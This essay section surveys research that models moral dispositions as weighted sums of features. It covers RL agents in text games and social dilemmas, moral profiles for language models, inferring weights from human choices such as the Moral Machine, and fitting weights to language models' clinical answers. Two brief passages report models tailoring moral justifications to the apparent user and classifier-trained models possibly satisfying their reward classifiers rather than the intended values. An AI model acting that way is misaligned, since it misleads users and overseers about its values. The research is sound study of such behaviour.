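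In *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, Lubbers (2023) used a weight of 100,000 to approximate giving morality infinite weight, so that the agent would take a moral action whenever one was available and otherwise pursue the game. But a morally significant action was nearly always available, so the agent rarely had reason to do anything else. Lubbers reports that agents with extreme weights soon got stuck in loops, while the agent with no moral weight reached about 7% of the game. The plots show some progress by the agent with the huge positive weight, although the discussion groups it with the agents that got stuck. At a weight of 10, the agents progressed again, but reached at most 3% of the game.

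All the Delft agents weigh the morality of only the next command, but they estimate progress further ahead. As Timmerman points out, morality therefore doesn't affect their long-term plans. An agent might not steal now but enter a situation where it can progress only by stealing. The weights would represent its disposition better if it applied them to feature expectations, which include the later theft.

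### Moral rewards in social dilemmas

Computer scientists have also given agents different moral rewards and let them play against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

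Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. In a single round, someone with a weight of 1 on their own payoff therefore cooperates if their weight on the other's payoff is above 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of about 27°. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) sets this weight by how many genes two simulated agents share. Agents that are three-quarters identical each maximize their own payoff plus three-quarters of the other's, so they would cooperate in this game.

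Tennant and colleagues compared a selfish agent with five moral ones:

- A utilitarian agent maximizes the sum of both payoffs.
- A deontological agent loses 5 points for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round.
- An equality agent earns more the closer the two payoffs are.
- A kindness agent earns a fixed reward for cooperating.
- A mixed agent has a weight of 0.5 on equality and 0.5 on kindness.

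Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every match 100 times. By the end, the selfish agent always defected, while the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated. The cooperative agents therefore did well with each other, but the selfish agent always exploited them. The equality agent defended itself by defecting against the selfish agent, but it also exploited the cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs. With longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate with them.

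The mixed agent's weights explain why its concern for equality didn't protect it against defectors. Against a defector, cooperating scores 0.4 for equality and 1 for kindness, while defecting scores 1 for equality and 0 for kindness. With equal weights of 0.5, cooperating totals 0.7 and defecting 0.5. Defecting scores higher only when the weight on equality exceeds 1/1.6 = 0.625. Tennant and colleagues also tried other weights and found that the agent became more defensive only when equality had a very high weight.

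Four different rewards produced the same behaviour, so an observer of these games could not tell a utilitarian agent from a deontological one. Once the other player has defected, the deontological agent scores 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so its reward does not explain why it lets the selfish agent exploit it. Its cooperation there must come from something else, such as how the program breaks ties.

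In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) later used similar rewards to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model. They described the game to the model without naming it and called the actions "action1" and "action2". One reward combined the model's own payoff with a penalty for defecting against a cooperator. Cooperating also costs 1 in their version of the game, so in a single round any penalty above 1 changes the choice. The models learned the moral strategies, and a model that had first learned to play selfishly could learn to stop.

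In an online summary of the same work, Tennant (2024) writes that the deontological strategy carried over to four other games better than the utilitarian one. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these games are too similar to the training game to show that a model has learned a general moral principle. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) points to a drawback of cooperative training, citing evidence that ethical constraints can make language models easier for selfish agents to exploit, as happened to the simpler agents.

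*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) replaces the other player's payoff with a different feature. It fine-tunes GPT-4o on the choices of a purely selfish player and of *homo moralis*, an idealized person from behavioural economics. *Homo moralis* gives some weight to their own payoff and the rest to the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. In the game above, they cooperate if the second weight is more than half the total. An altruist and *homo moralis* can make the same choices in this game for different reasons.

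### Moral profiles for language models

In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) represent a user's values as a "Moral Profile Vector" c, with one number for each of the five moral foundations. The ideal reply for that user maximizes the weighted sum r·c, where r lists how well the reply satisfies each foundation.

Five copies of a language model with 12 billion parameters were each fine-tuned to satisfy one moral foundation. The estimated probability that a reply conformed to the target foundation rose from 75% to 97% for care, from 74% to 98% for loyalty and from 85% to 92% for fairness. The classifiers that made these estimates also supplied the training rewards, so the gains may partly reflect learning to satisfy the classifiers rather than the foundations.

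Another model then combines the five replies into one, taking the user's profile into account. It learns to reproduce reference answers from a dataset and never calculates r·c. Dognin and colleagues evaluated it by how many words and phrases its answers share with those references, and it scored higher than the alternatives. These scores don't show that changing the profile changes the reply in the right direction. Testing that would require asking the same question with different profiles and comparing the replies.

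Researchers can also try to move a trained model toward a target profile. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) measures models' profiles with a Norwegian version of the moral foundations questionnaire, then tries to shift those profiles by adding a persona description to the prompt or a vector to the model's internal activations.

Such a profile is a disposition only if it holds outside the questionnaire. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models endorsed a principle in the abstract but contradicted it in concrete cases, or changed their moral justifications depending on who the user seemed to be. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds separate but overlapping directions for six foundations in models' internal activity. The directions for moral dilemmas were only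 partly combinations of the directions for the foundations in conflict, and most of their variation was specific to the conflict. Adjusting a model's response to each foundation separately may therefore not control how it resolves conflicts between them.

### Cruelty and callousness

In this model, a callous person gives zero weight to other people's comfort, and a cruel person gives it negative weight. This difference may not be visible when the friend asks about the manuscript. Ana, with weights of (0.7, 0.3) on honesty and comfort, gives frank criticism, and so do a callous adviser with weights of (1, 0) and a cruel one with weights of (0.7, −0.3).

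Two further replies would tell them apart. One is as honest as frank criticism but kinder, at (10, 5). Ana prefers it to frank criticism, the callous adviser is indifferent between the two, and the cruel adviser prefers frank criticism. The other is slightly less honest and deliberately wounding, at (9, −10). Its total for the cruel adviser is 6.3 + 3 = 9.3, against 7 for frank criticism, so he chooses it. The callous adviser doesn't, because it is one point less honest and he gives no weight to kindness or cruelty.

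A small fine for upsetting people would make the callous adviser choose the kinder reply, but the cruel adviser would need a fine larger than the value he places on the friend's distress. An agent that gives harm zero weight can still do great damage if the harm is a side effect of something else it wants, or if, like Timmerman's loyalty agent, it has no reason to stop.

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) created antisocial agents by reversing the rewards they used for moral agents. One minimizes the sum of both payoffs, and another earns points for defecting against a cooperator. They mixed these with selfish and prosocial agents in populations of 16 and let the agents choose their partners. Some of the moral types led selfish agents to cooperate more. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, however, the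 selfish agent and these two antisocial agents all have no reason to cooperate, so the game does little to distinguish malice from indifference.

A competitor and a sadist may both have weights of (1, −1) on the two payoffs, so a negative weight on the other person's payoff is not enough to identify cruelty. The best way to distinguish them is to use more specific features. The competitor cares about being ahead and the sadist about the other person's pain, so they would disagree about a prank that hurts someone without changing the score. The students in Zurich who took money from richer partners gave little sign of sadism, since they stopped when they were ahead. Using more specific features works, but it moves part of the explanation from the weights to the features. If we need a feature for "pain that I cause and enjoy", the weight on it measures only how strong the cruelty is.

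### What a person notices

Virtue ethicists, who treat good character as central to ethics, have a more serious objection. They argue that character lies partly in what a person notices, before any weighing begins. In *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991), Lawrence Blum describes John and Joan sitting on a crowded train, near a woman who is standing with two full shopping bags. Joan notices that the woman is uncomfortable. John sees the woman but doesn't notice her discomfort, so it never occurs to him to offer his seat.

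John might gladly stand up if someone pointed the woman out, so he may give as much weight to other people's comfort as Joan does. He stayed seated because the woman's discomfort didn't enter his feature scores. A weight vector is therefore an incomplete description of his character.

One reply is that attention depends on weights too. Suppose standing would cost John 3 points of comfort and spare a tired passenger 10. One passenger in five is tired, and looking around to check costs 0.1 points. If his weight on his own comfort is 1 and his weight on a stranger's is v, looking is worth

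0.2 × (10v − 3) − 0.1 = 2v − 0.7

which is positive if v is above 0.35. Someone who gives strangers no weight has no reason to look, while someone who cares about them does. People whose weight is between 0.3 and 0.35 would give up their seats if they noticed a tired passenger, but they don't find it worth their while to check.

This accounts for deliberate attention, but Joan saw that the woman was uncomfortable without deciding to look. A better reply adds a second set of numbers to the description of a person, giving the chance that they notice each feature. If John and Joan both have a v of 0.8, but Joan notices discomfort 90% of the time and John 20%, she will give up her seat in nine such cases out of ten and he will in two. An observer who assumed that both had noticed would infer that John cared less. On this reply, the weighted sum still describes how people choose once they have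 seen what is at stake, but two people with the same w can differ in character.

People can also learn to notice, and virtue ethicists since Aristotle have held that character develops through practice. The model's weights can change over time too. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) represents simulated agents' courage and generosity as numbers that they adjust in response to praise and blame, their own success or the example of others. Among agents that did not learn, the most self-sacrificing tended to die before reproducing, and in one run average courage had fallen to −0.45 after 1,000 rounds. Agents that learned from praise and blame did only slightly better than those that didn't learn. The simulation shows how weights might develop, but its designers chose in advance which features the agents could perceive.

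John McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that when a virtuous person sees what a situation requires, competing temptations are "silenced", meaning that they don't count as reasons at all, rather than being outweighed. Suppose Joan could earn $50 by betraying a friend. In a weighted sum, the money counts in favour of betrayal, even if loyalty has far more weight. On McDowell's account, the money gives her no reason to betray her friend, although the same $50 would be a good reason to take an honest job. The contribution of the money then depends on whether loyalty is at stake, so no separate weight on money can represent it.

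## Inferring weights from people's choices

In most of the examples so far, we knew an agent's weights and worked out the choice. Researchers who study real people usually have only the choices and must infer the weights from them. Most assume that people know how the options score and generally pick the one they value more. If people don't know how the options score, an observer can mistake a belief for a weight, as in Dora's case.

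### Two choices by a stranger

Suppose all we know about Gus is how he answered two friends. The first showed him a manuscript like the one in the original example, and he chose frank criticism (10, 0) over tactful criticism (6, 6), so his weight on honesty, h, must be above the threshold of 0.6.

The second friend asked Gus the same question that Ana answered earlier. Like Ana, Gus chose a kind exaggeration, at (9, 8), over a blunt answer, at (10, 2). The feature difference in favour of exaggerating is (−1, 6), so 6(1 − h) − h must be positive, which puts h below 6/7, or about 0.86. Together, the two choices put h between 0.6 and 0.86. Ana's weights fit both choices, but Ben's and Cleo's do not. The exaggeration alone does not show that Gus cares little about honesty, because it rules out only people who would give up more than six points of comfort for one point of honesty.

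In general, choosing a over b rules out all the weight vectors on one side of the plane where w·Δφ is zero. With two weights that add up to 1, the plane reduces to a single threshold.

When there are more features, each choice leaves a wider range of weights possible. Suppose Gus may also care about usefulness, on which frank criticism of the manuscript scores 2 and tactful criticism 6, and that his two possible answers to the second friend were equally useful. His frankness rules out 80% of the triangle of possible weights, and his exaggeration rules out half of the rest. The remaining tenth is a triangle whose corners, in the order honesty, comfort and usefulness, are (0.60, 0.40, 0), (0.86, 0.14, 0) and (0.52, 0.09, 0.39). Gus's weight on usefulness could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.39.

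Choices also reveal little about people's weights when the features rise and fall together. If one reply scores (8, 8) and another (5, 5), everyone with positive weights picks the first. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had this problem when they tried to learn the values of simulated drivers in a road network modelled on Shanghai, where the values were correlated.

### Choosing the next question

An observer who can ask questions doesn't have to wait for informative choices. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) treats each answer as a constraint on the weights. If the person prefers a to b, w·Δφ must be at least some small positive number, and if the person is indifferent, it must be zero. Without that minimum, setting every weight to zero would satisfy every constraint. The paper also limits the total size of the weights.

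To choose the next question, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest lead that one option could have over the other under the weights still possible. If both leads have the same sign, the answer is already known and the question is useless. For Gus, frankness leads praise by at least 2 under every honesty weight from 0.6 to 0.86, so we learn nothing by asking him to choose between them. It would be better to ask whether he would accept eight fewer points of comfort for three more points of honesty. The lead could be anything from −1.4 to 1.4, and we would learn from his answer whether his honesty weight is above or below about 0.73, which halves the remaining range.

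Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues create the options in such a question by drawing feature scores at random from a plausible range, even if no real course of events would produce them. They ask only about pairs that differ on at most two features, hoping these are easier to judge. They tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving. The answers came from a known reward function or a language model, so the tests don't show whether people can answer such questions reliably.

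### Choices with noise

If Gus is tactful about a third friend's manuscript with exactly the same scores, this reply implies an honesty weight below 0.6, which contradicts the weight above 0.6 implied by his first reply. The only weight that allows both replies is 0.6 itself, at which he would be indifferent between honesty and tact. One careless reply could produce this contradiction even if a person's values never changed.

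Under the logit rule, a choice makes some weights more probable and others less so, without ruling any out. Suppose Gus has the same weights as Ana, Ben or Cleo, and we initially consider the three equally likely. The table shows how probable each of his first two choices would be under each set of weights, and how probable each set is after we see both choices.

| Possible weights (honesty, comfort) | Chance of frankness over tact | Chance of exaggerating | Probability after both choices |
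|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's (0.7, 0.3) | 73% | 75% | 65% |
| Ben's (0.3, 0.7) | 5% | 98% | 6% |
| Cleo's (0.5, 0.5) | 27% | 92% | 29% |

We get the last column by multiplying the two chances in each row and dividing by the sum of the three products. The frank reply alone raises the probability of Ana's weights from 33% to 70%. The exaggeration then lowers it to 65%, because Ben and Cleo would be even more likely to exaggerate. If Gus had instead been frank about five such manuscripts in a row, the probability of Ana's weights would be above 99%.

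### Judgments about self-driving cars

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this method to moral judgments collected on their website, the Moral Machine. The site shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks what the car should do. In one scene, the car can continue and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the light, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults. Each session has 13 scenes. By October 2017 the site had collected more than 30 million answers from over three million people.

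*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes each outcome by who survives. The Moral Machine site has 20 kinds of character, such as an old man or a female doctor, and also varies whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians and whether the pedestrians have a green light. A table of zeros and ones converts the 24 counts that describe an outcome into counts of 18 abstract features. For example, a female doctor counts once as female and once as a doctor. The model can then give each respondent a weight on "doctor" that applies to every doctor in every scene.

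The value of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features, and the logit rule gives the probability of swerving. Suppose a respondent gives a weight of 1 to each human life, an extra 0.5 to a child and −0.4 to anyone crossing against the light. In the scene above, swerving saves the three pedestrians and is worth 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. Continuing saves the passengers and is worth 3.5. Swerving is worth 1.7 less, so this respondent would choose it about 15% of the time.

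Thirteen answers are too few to determine 18 weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore treat each respondent as a member of a group and assume that

wᵢ ~ Normal(m, Σ)

Here wᵢ is the weight vector of respondent i, m is the average weight vector of the group, and Σ describes how much members' weights differ for each feature and which weights tend to vary together. The model estimates all of these at once. If a respondent has never seen a scene with a pregnant woman, the model starts from the group's average weight on pregnancy. If people who care more than average about infants also tend to care more about pregnant women, the model raises or lowers that estimate depending on how much the respondent's other answers suggest they care about infants.

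Knowledge of the group also changes what we can infer from a single choice. Suppose 80% of the people in Gus's town have Ben's weights, 10% have Ana's and 10% have Cleo's. After one frank reply, the probability that Gus has Ana's weights is 53%, compared with 70% when we considered all three equally likely. A few more frank replies would outweigh what we know about the town.

In a first demonstration, Kim and colleagues applied the model to 99 respondents from Denmark and found noticeable differences between individuals. They then drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents around the world, fitted the weights to each person's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. They compared their model with three simpler ones:

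- A character model gives everyone the same weights on the original characters and circumstances.
- A feature model gives everyone the same weights on the 18 abstract features.
- An isolated model gives each person their own weights on the 18 features, but learns nothing about one person from anyone else.

As the samples grew, the full model, the character model and the feature model all predicted better. The isolated model did not, because answers from other people can't affect its predictions. The feature model beat the character model, which suggests that people's judgments about different characters have something in common. The full model beat the feature model, so allowing people to have different weights improved the predictions. The full model also beat the isolated model, so information about the group helped too. Kim and colleagues report the accuracies only in a graph, so it is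 hard to say how large these gains were.

This is a real test of weight inference on individuals, because the five predicted judgments were not used to fit the model. But each person made those judgments in the same sitting and about the same kind of scene. A moral disposition should also appear on other days and in other kinds of conflict, and Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether weights learned in one domain apply in another. They assume for simplicity that the features' effects add up, although some features in the Moral Machine data appear to interact.

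Response times provide a different kind of evidence. Kim and colleagues took 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States, excluded any that took more than two minutes, and compared response times with how far the model's predicted probability was from 50%. People answered more slowly when the probability was closer to 50%. The model was fitted only to the choices, so this suggests that the differences in value it estimates between options correspond to how difficult people found the decisions. Another possible explanation is that crowded scenes take longer to read and may also be harder for the model to predict.

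If the link is real, response times would help infer weights. A person with an honesty weight of 0.61 and one with a weight of 1 would both be frank about the manuscript, but the first should hesitate longer. Kim and colleagues propose adding response times to the model for this reason.

### Differences between countries

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, they found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and China. The Southern cluster, which includes many Latin American countries, had a stronger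 preference for the young and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

Some of the differences correlated with features of the societies. Respondents from more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger number of people. Those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more between characters of high and low social status.

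These results don't give weight vectors for countries. For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often respondents spared characters who had it, averaged over everything else in the scenes. A difference between two countries in this average may come from different weights or from different amounts of noise, because careless answers pull every average towards zero. Noise alone can't explain the differences between clusters, because it would weaken every preference, whereas the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for the young and a weaker one for humans over pets. The respondents were also volunteers, most of them men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, so they don't represent their countries.

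De Freitas and colleagues argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that such choices are very rare on real roads, and that a car could hardly recognize one in time or control its movements well enough to carry out a decision. The scenes are also unrealistic in that respondents know exactly who will die and what each person does for a living. This lack of realism is a drawback for programming cars, but it helps in inferring weights. Since every respondent knows the outcomes, different forecasts can't explain their different answers.

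The site also forces people to choose between two groups, which is a more serious problem for our purposes. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray gave respondents a third option, in which the car treats everyone equally regardless of age, sex or status, and most of them chose it. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age may still save the child if she has to choose between a child and an adult. A program fitted only to that choice will assign a positive weight to youth. The weight may predict her answers on the site correctly but be a poor guide to how she wants cars to behave.

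### Learning the features as well as the weights

The designers of the Moral Machine knew the features because they had created the characters, but there is no agreed list of features for something as varied as a chatbot's answers. Companies train language models partly with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and a program learns a reward function from their preferences, usually a single function for everybody.

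*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with ignoring differences between users. Suppose 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer another. A system that can't distinguish between users could always give the more popular answer, which would leave 49% dissatisfied every time. Or it could give each answer in proportion to how many users prefer it, which would leave everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A system with information about each user's preference could satisfy them all.

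The harm from ignoring people's differences depends on which answers are available. Suppose 51% of people have Ana's weights and 49% have Ben's, so the average weight on honesty is 0.504. If the only options are frankness and praise, a reward with the average weights selects frankness for everyone, and people like Ben get a reply worth 3 to them instead of one worth 7. If tact is also available, the same reward selects that compromise, which is worth only one point less to each person than their favorite reply. Ignoring differences does so much harm in the case of Barreto and colleagues because there is no good compromise.

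Their solution models person h's reward for an answer y to a prompt x as the weighted sum w_h·φ(x, y). During training, a neural network learns the features φ and a weight vector for each rater from many raters' comparisons. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, using the same logit calculation we used for Gus. Raters never have to explain their reasons. Once the system has a user's weights, it could pass them to a method such as generalized policy improvement, which André Barreto helped develop, to get behaviour suited to that user without training a new policy.

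Learning the features makes the weights harder to interpret. For example, a program could describe every reply to the friend by two features, honesty plus comfort and honesty minus comfort. Ana's weights on these would be (0.5, 0.2) and Ben's (0.5, −0.2). The totals are the same as before. For Ana, 0.5 times the sum plus 0.2 times the difference equals 0.7 times honesty plus 0.3 times comfort. We can't tell from choices which pair of features is right, so a learned weight vector may predict Ana's behaviour perfectly even though none of its weights represents how much she values honesty.

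Barreto and colleagues also ask how to collect the data. They prove a limit on how far a model's average error on its training data can differ from its average error across the whole population. The main part of the limit depends on

(W/n + B)/m

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons each one makes, W is how much the error varies within a person's comparisons, and B is how much it varies between people. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term, so a model that has learned from a few people may fit the public poorly however much data they provide. If W and B are equal, the expression is about 50 times larger for ten raters with 100 comparisons each than for 1,000 raters with one each.

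### Simulated raters and real preferences

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They calculated 13 features of each answer, such as its length, the number of adverbs and the number of synonyms for words in the prompt. Each user had a weight of 1 for each feature they liked and −1 for each they disliked, which allows 8,192 possible users, and always preferred the answer with the higher weighted sum. The program received the text and the users' preferences, but not the 13 features, and had to learn 32 features of its own.

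After ten comparisons by a new user, the weighted-sum model predicted that user's other preferences correctly about 70% of the time. A reward model that treated everyone alike did worse, and refitting its final layer to the user made no difference. This is probably because a feature cancels out of the average reward when some raters like it as much as others dislike it, so the model can fit the average without learning that feature. For an audience split evenly between Ana and Ben, for instance, the model can use just the sum of honesty and comfort. The large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, predicted no better than chance.

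The result against a rival method, *variational preference learning*, was much closer. This method, by Poddar and colleagues, summarizes a user's earlier comparisons in a hidden variable and feeds it to the reward model, without requiring a weighted sum. It scored 61.49% on new comparisons by users in its training data. Barreto and colleagues reproduced that test as closely as they could, and their weighted sum scored 61.61%, effectively a tie. The weighted sum is simpler to fit to a new user, but this result gives no reason to think it describes preferences better.

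The simulated users suit the method unusually well, since their preferences are weighted sums and they never make mistakes. They also choose answers for their adverbs, which few people do. In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of people, eight for one dataset and ten for another. They trained the program on all but one of these reward models and used 50 comparisons to adapt it to the one left out. In most cases, the adapted program matched or beat the models without personal features.

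Those reward models learned from human preferences, but each represents an average over many people. They agreed so often that the researchers removed every comparison on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. Results on the remaining comparisons show that the method can detect disagreement where it exists, but they don't show how much it would help in ordinary use, where people may agree more. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals but have not yet tested this.

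### Grouping people by their weights

Researchers can fit a weight vector for each of a few groups, a middle option between one for everyone and one for each person. In their 2026 work on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues jointly learn a shared scoring of behaviour on each value, a weight vector for each group, and a policy that suits each group's weights.

They form the groups with a procedure called expectation-maximization. Suppose we want to divide 20 advisers into two groups and begin with guesses of 0.3 and 0.7 for the honesty weight. We assign each adviser to whichever guess reproduces more of their choices, then refit each group's weight to its members' choices. Some advisers will now fit the other group better, so we repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. The result depends on the initial guesses, so the algorithm occasionally makes random changes to avoid getting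 stuck in a poor grouping.

Using more groups reproduces people's choices better, but some of the groups may be nearly identical. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore reward a solution for matching each agent's preferences and for keeping the groups distinct. They prioritize the shared scores so that the algorithm can't improve its predictions by changing what a value means.

They tested it on two simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters who balanced professional procedure against saving lives at any cost, and the other had 28 drivers who weighed reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The table shows how often each method reproduced comparisons that were not in its training data.

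| Method | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping from a fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| An existing method, with agents grouped afterwards | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Grouping with new questions during learning | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The researchers created five groups of firefighters, and the new method found four or five. They gave the drivers 14 different weight vectors, but the method found only four to six groups. It could still reproduce about 91% of the drivers' comparisons because similar weights usually lead to the same preference.

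Inferred weights may predict people's preferences well and still be unsafe to act on. For the firefighters, in the first row of the table, the weights and scores learned from a fixed set of comparisons predicted preferences almost as well as the existing method, but the policies that maximized the resulting rewards were useless. For some weights, the best of these policies fell short of the best possible weighted sum by about 47 points, averaged over ten runs. With the new method, the largest shortfall averaged 0.17. The fixed comparisons apparently contained too little information about the behaviour a policy would discover when maximizing the reward. The new method avoids this by asking the agents to compare examples of behaviour from the policies it is currently learning.

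Even the new method's policies were often slightly worse than the best available. In the firefighter task, fewer than half of the groups' policies were exactly on the true trade-off curve. Sometimes two groups had different preferences but the same policy, which can happen when their weight vectors lie between the same thresholds.

### Train travellers in Switzerland

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of this method on real people. They used a survey in which 388 Swiss travellers each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that travellers cared about saving time, saving money and comfort, and defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent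 trains.

A single weight vector reproduced 80.7% of the travellers' choices on average. It gave almost all the weight to comfort and none to time or cost, which would be surprising as a description of what train travellers value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' definition of comfort did not rank the two routes in 28% of the comparisons, because one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. They suggest that the program, whose comfort scores were unconstrained in these cases, may have set them in ways that helped it predict the choices. The "comfort" score may then reflect much of what made a route attractive, and its weight would be poor evidence of how the travellers valued comfort in the usual sense.

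Three groups reproduced 84.5% of the choices:

| Group | Average size | Main weights | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

Even the two most similar groups would disagree about more than 40% of the choices. But using three weight vectors instead of one increased the share of choices reproduced correctly by only 3.8 percentage points, or about one more correct choice for every three travellers. Some gain is inevitable when a program can assign each person to whichever of three weight vectors fits best. The number of groups was also partly a matter of judgment. Two groups scored best on the researchers' own index, but the researchers chose three because two reproduced the choices hardly better than one.

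Trip purpose, which the program did not use, provides better evidence for the groups. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the sample. Business travellers have an obvious reason to pay for a faster train, particularly if an employer buys the ticket, so the groups seem to reflect real differences in what people wanted.

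Those differences may depend more on the journey than on the person. Each traveller answered about one kind of trip, so the survey can't show whether someone who paid to save time on a business trip would do the same on holiday. The Zurich experiment on sharing money came closer to measuring a disposition, because the students repeated it after three months and also played other games. Researchers would need to ask the same travellers about several kinds of journey to find out whether their weights were equally stable.

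## Weights inferred from language models

Researchers can infer a language model's weights much as they infer a person's, by fitting a weighted sum to its choices. A model is easier to study in some ways, because researchers can ask it the same question repeatedly in separate conversations, change one sentence of the question, or record the model's internal activity while it answers. But a model can also play whatever character the prompt describes, so it is less clear whether the inferred weights belong to the model or to the character.

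### Fifty clinical dilemmas

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with 25 physicians in the United States. Their test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. The features are the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Every case sets at least one principle against another. A recommendation scores +1 on each principle it promotes, −1 on each it violates and 0 on the rest, so each entry in the feature difference between two recommendations is a whole number from −2 to 2.

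OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published ones and proposed the tags. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60, and revised the tags in 18 of the 50 they kept. The 25 physicians on the panel, who saw no tags, then answered each case once in an unpaid online survey. In January 2026, each model answered each case ten times, with instructions to respond as an experienced physician advising a patient.

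Chandak and colleagues fitted four weights to each set of answers using the logit rule. They then converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a principle = e^(its weight/0.262) / (the sum of the same expression for all four principles)

They chose the constant 0.262 because it best recovered the known weights of 500 simulated decision-makers.

### An involuntary psychiatric hold

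In one case, a doctor can hold a patient involuntarily in a psychiatric emergency or discharge them. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. If discharge has the opposite tags, the feature difference (hold minus discharge) is (−2, 2, 2, −2), with the principles in the order autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice.

The physicians' pooled answers gave shares of 43.7%, 28.6%, 14.8% and 12.9%. Working backwards, the weight on autonomy is 0.320 higher than the weight on justice, because 0.262 × ln(43.7/12.9) = 0.320. The weights on beneficence and nonmaleficence are 0.209 and 0.036 higher than the weight on justice. The hold's lead is therefore

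2 × (0.209 + 0.036 − 0.320 − 0) = −0.15

and the logit rule gives a 46% chance of choosing the hold. We don't need to know the weight on justice itself, because adding the same amount to all four weights leaves this lead unchanged.

The table gives the shares for some of the physicians and models, with the chance of a hold calculated in the same way.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Calculated chance of hold |
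|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 46% |
| Physician with the highest share for autonomy | 81.3% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 22% |
| Physician with the lowest share for autonomy | 16.7% | 54.5% | 12.9% | 15.9% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 61% |
| DeepSeek Chat (DeepSeek) | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 78% |
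| Sonar Pro (Perplexity) | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 50% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same chance of choosing the hold, but GPT-5.2 gives most weight to beneficence and Claude to nonmaleficence. Grok 4 and Sonar Pro give autonomy little weight but still have about a 50% chance of choosing the hold, because they give a lot of weight to justice, which, like autonomy, counts against it.

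The shares depend only on the differences between the weights, so they don't determine how much of one value the physicians would give up for another. If the physicians' weight on justice were 0.1, their weight on autonomy would be 0.42, and they would give up about four points of justice for one of autonomy. If their weight on justice were 1, their weight on autonomy would be 1.32, and they would give up only 1.3 points. The shares would be the same in both cases.

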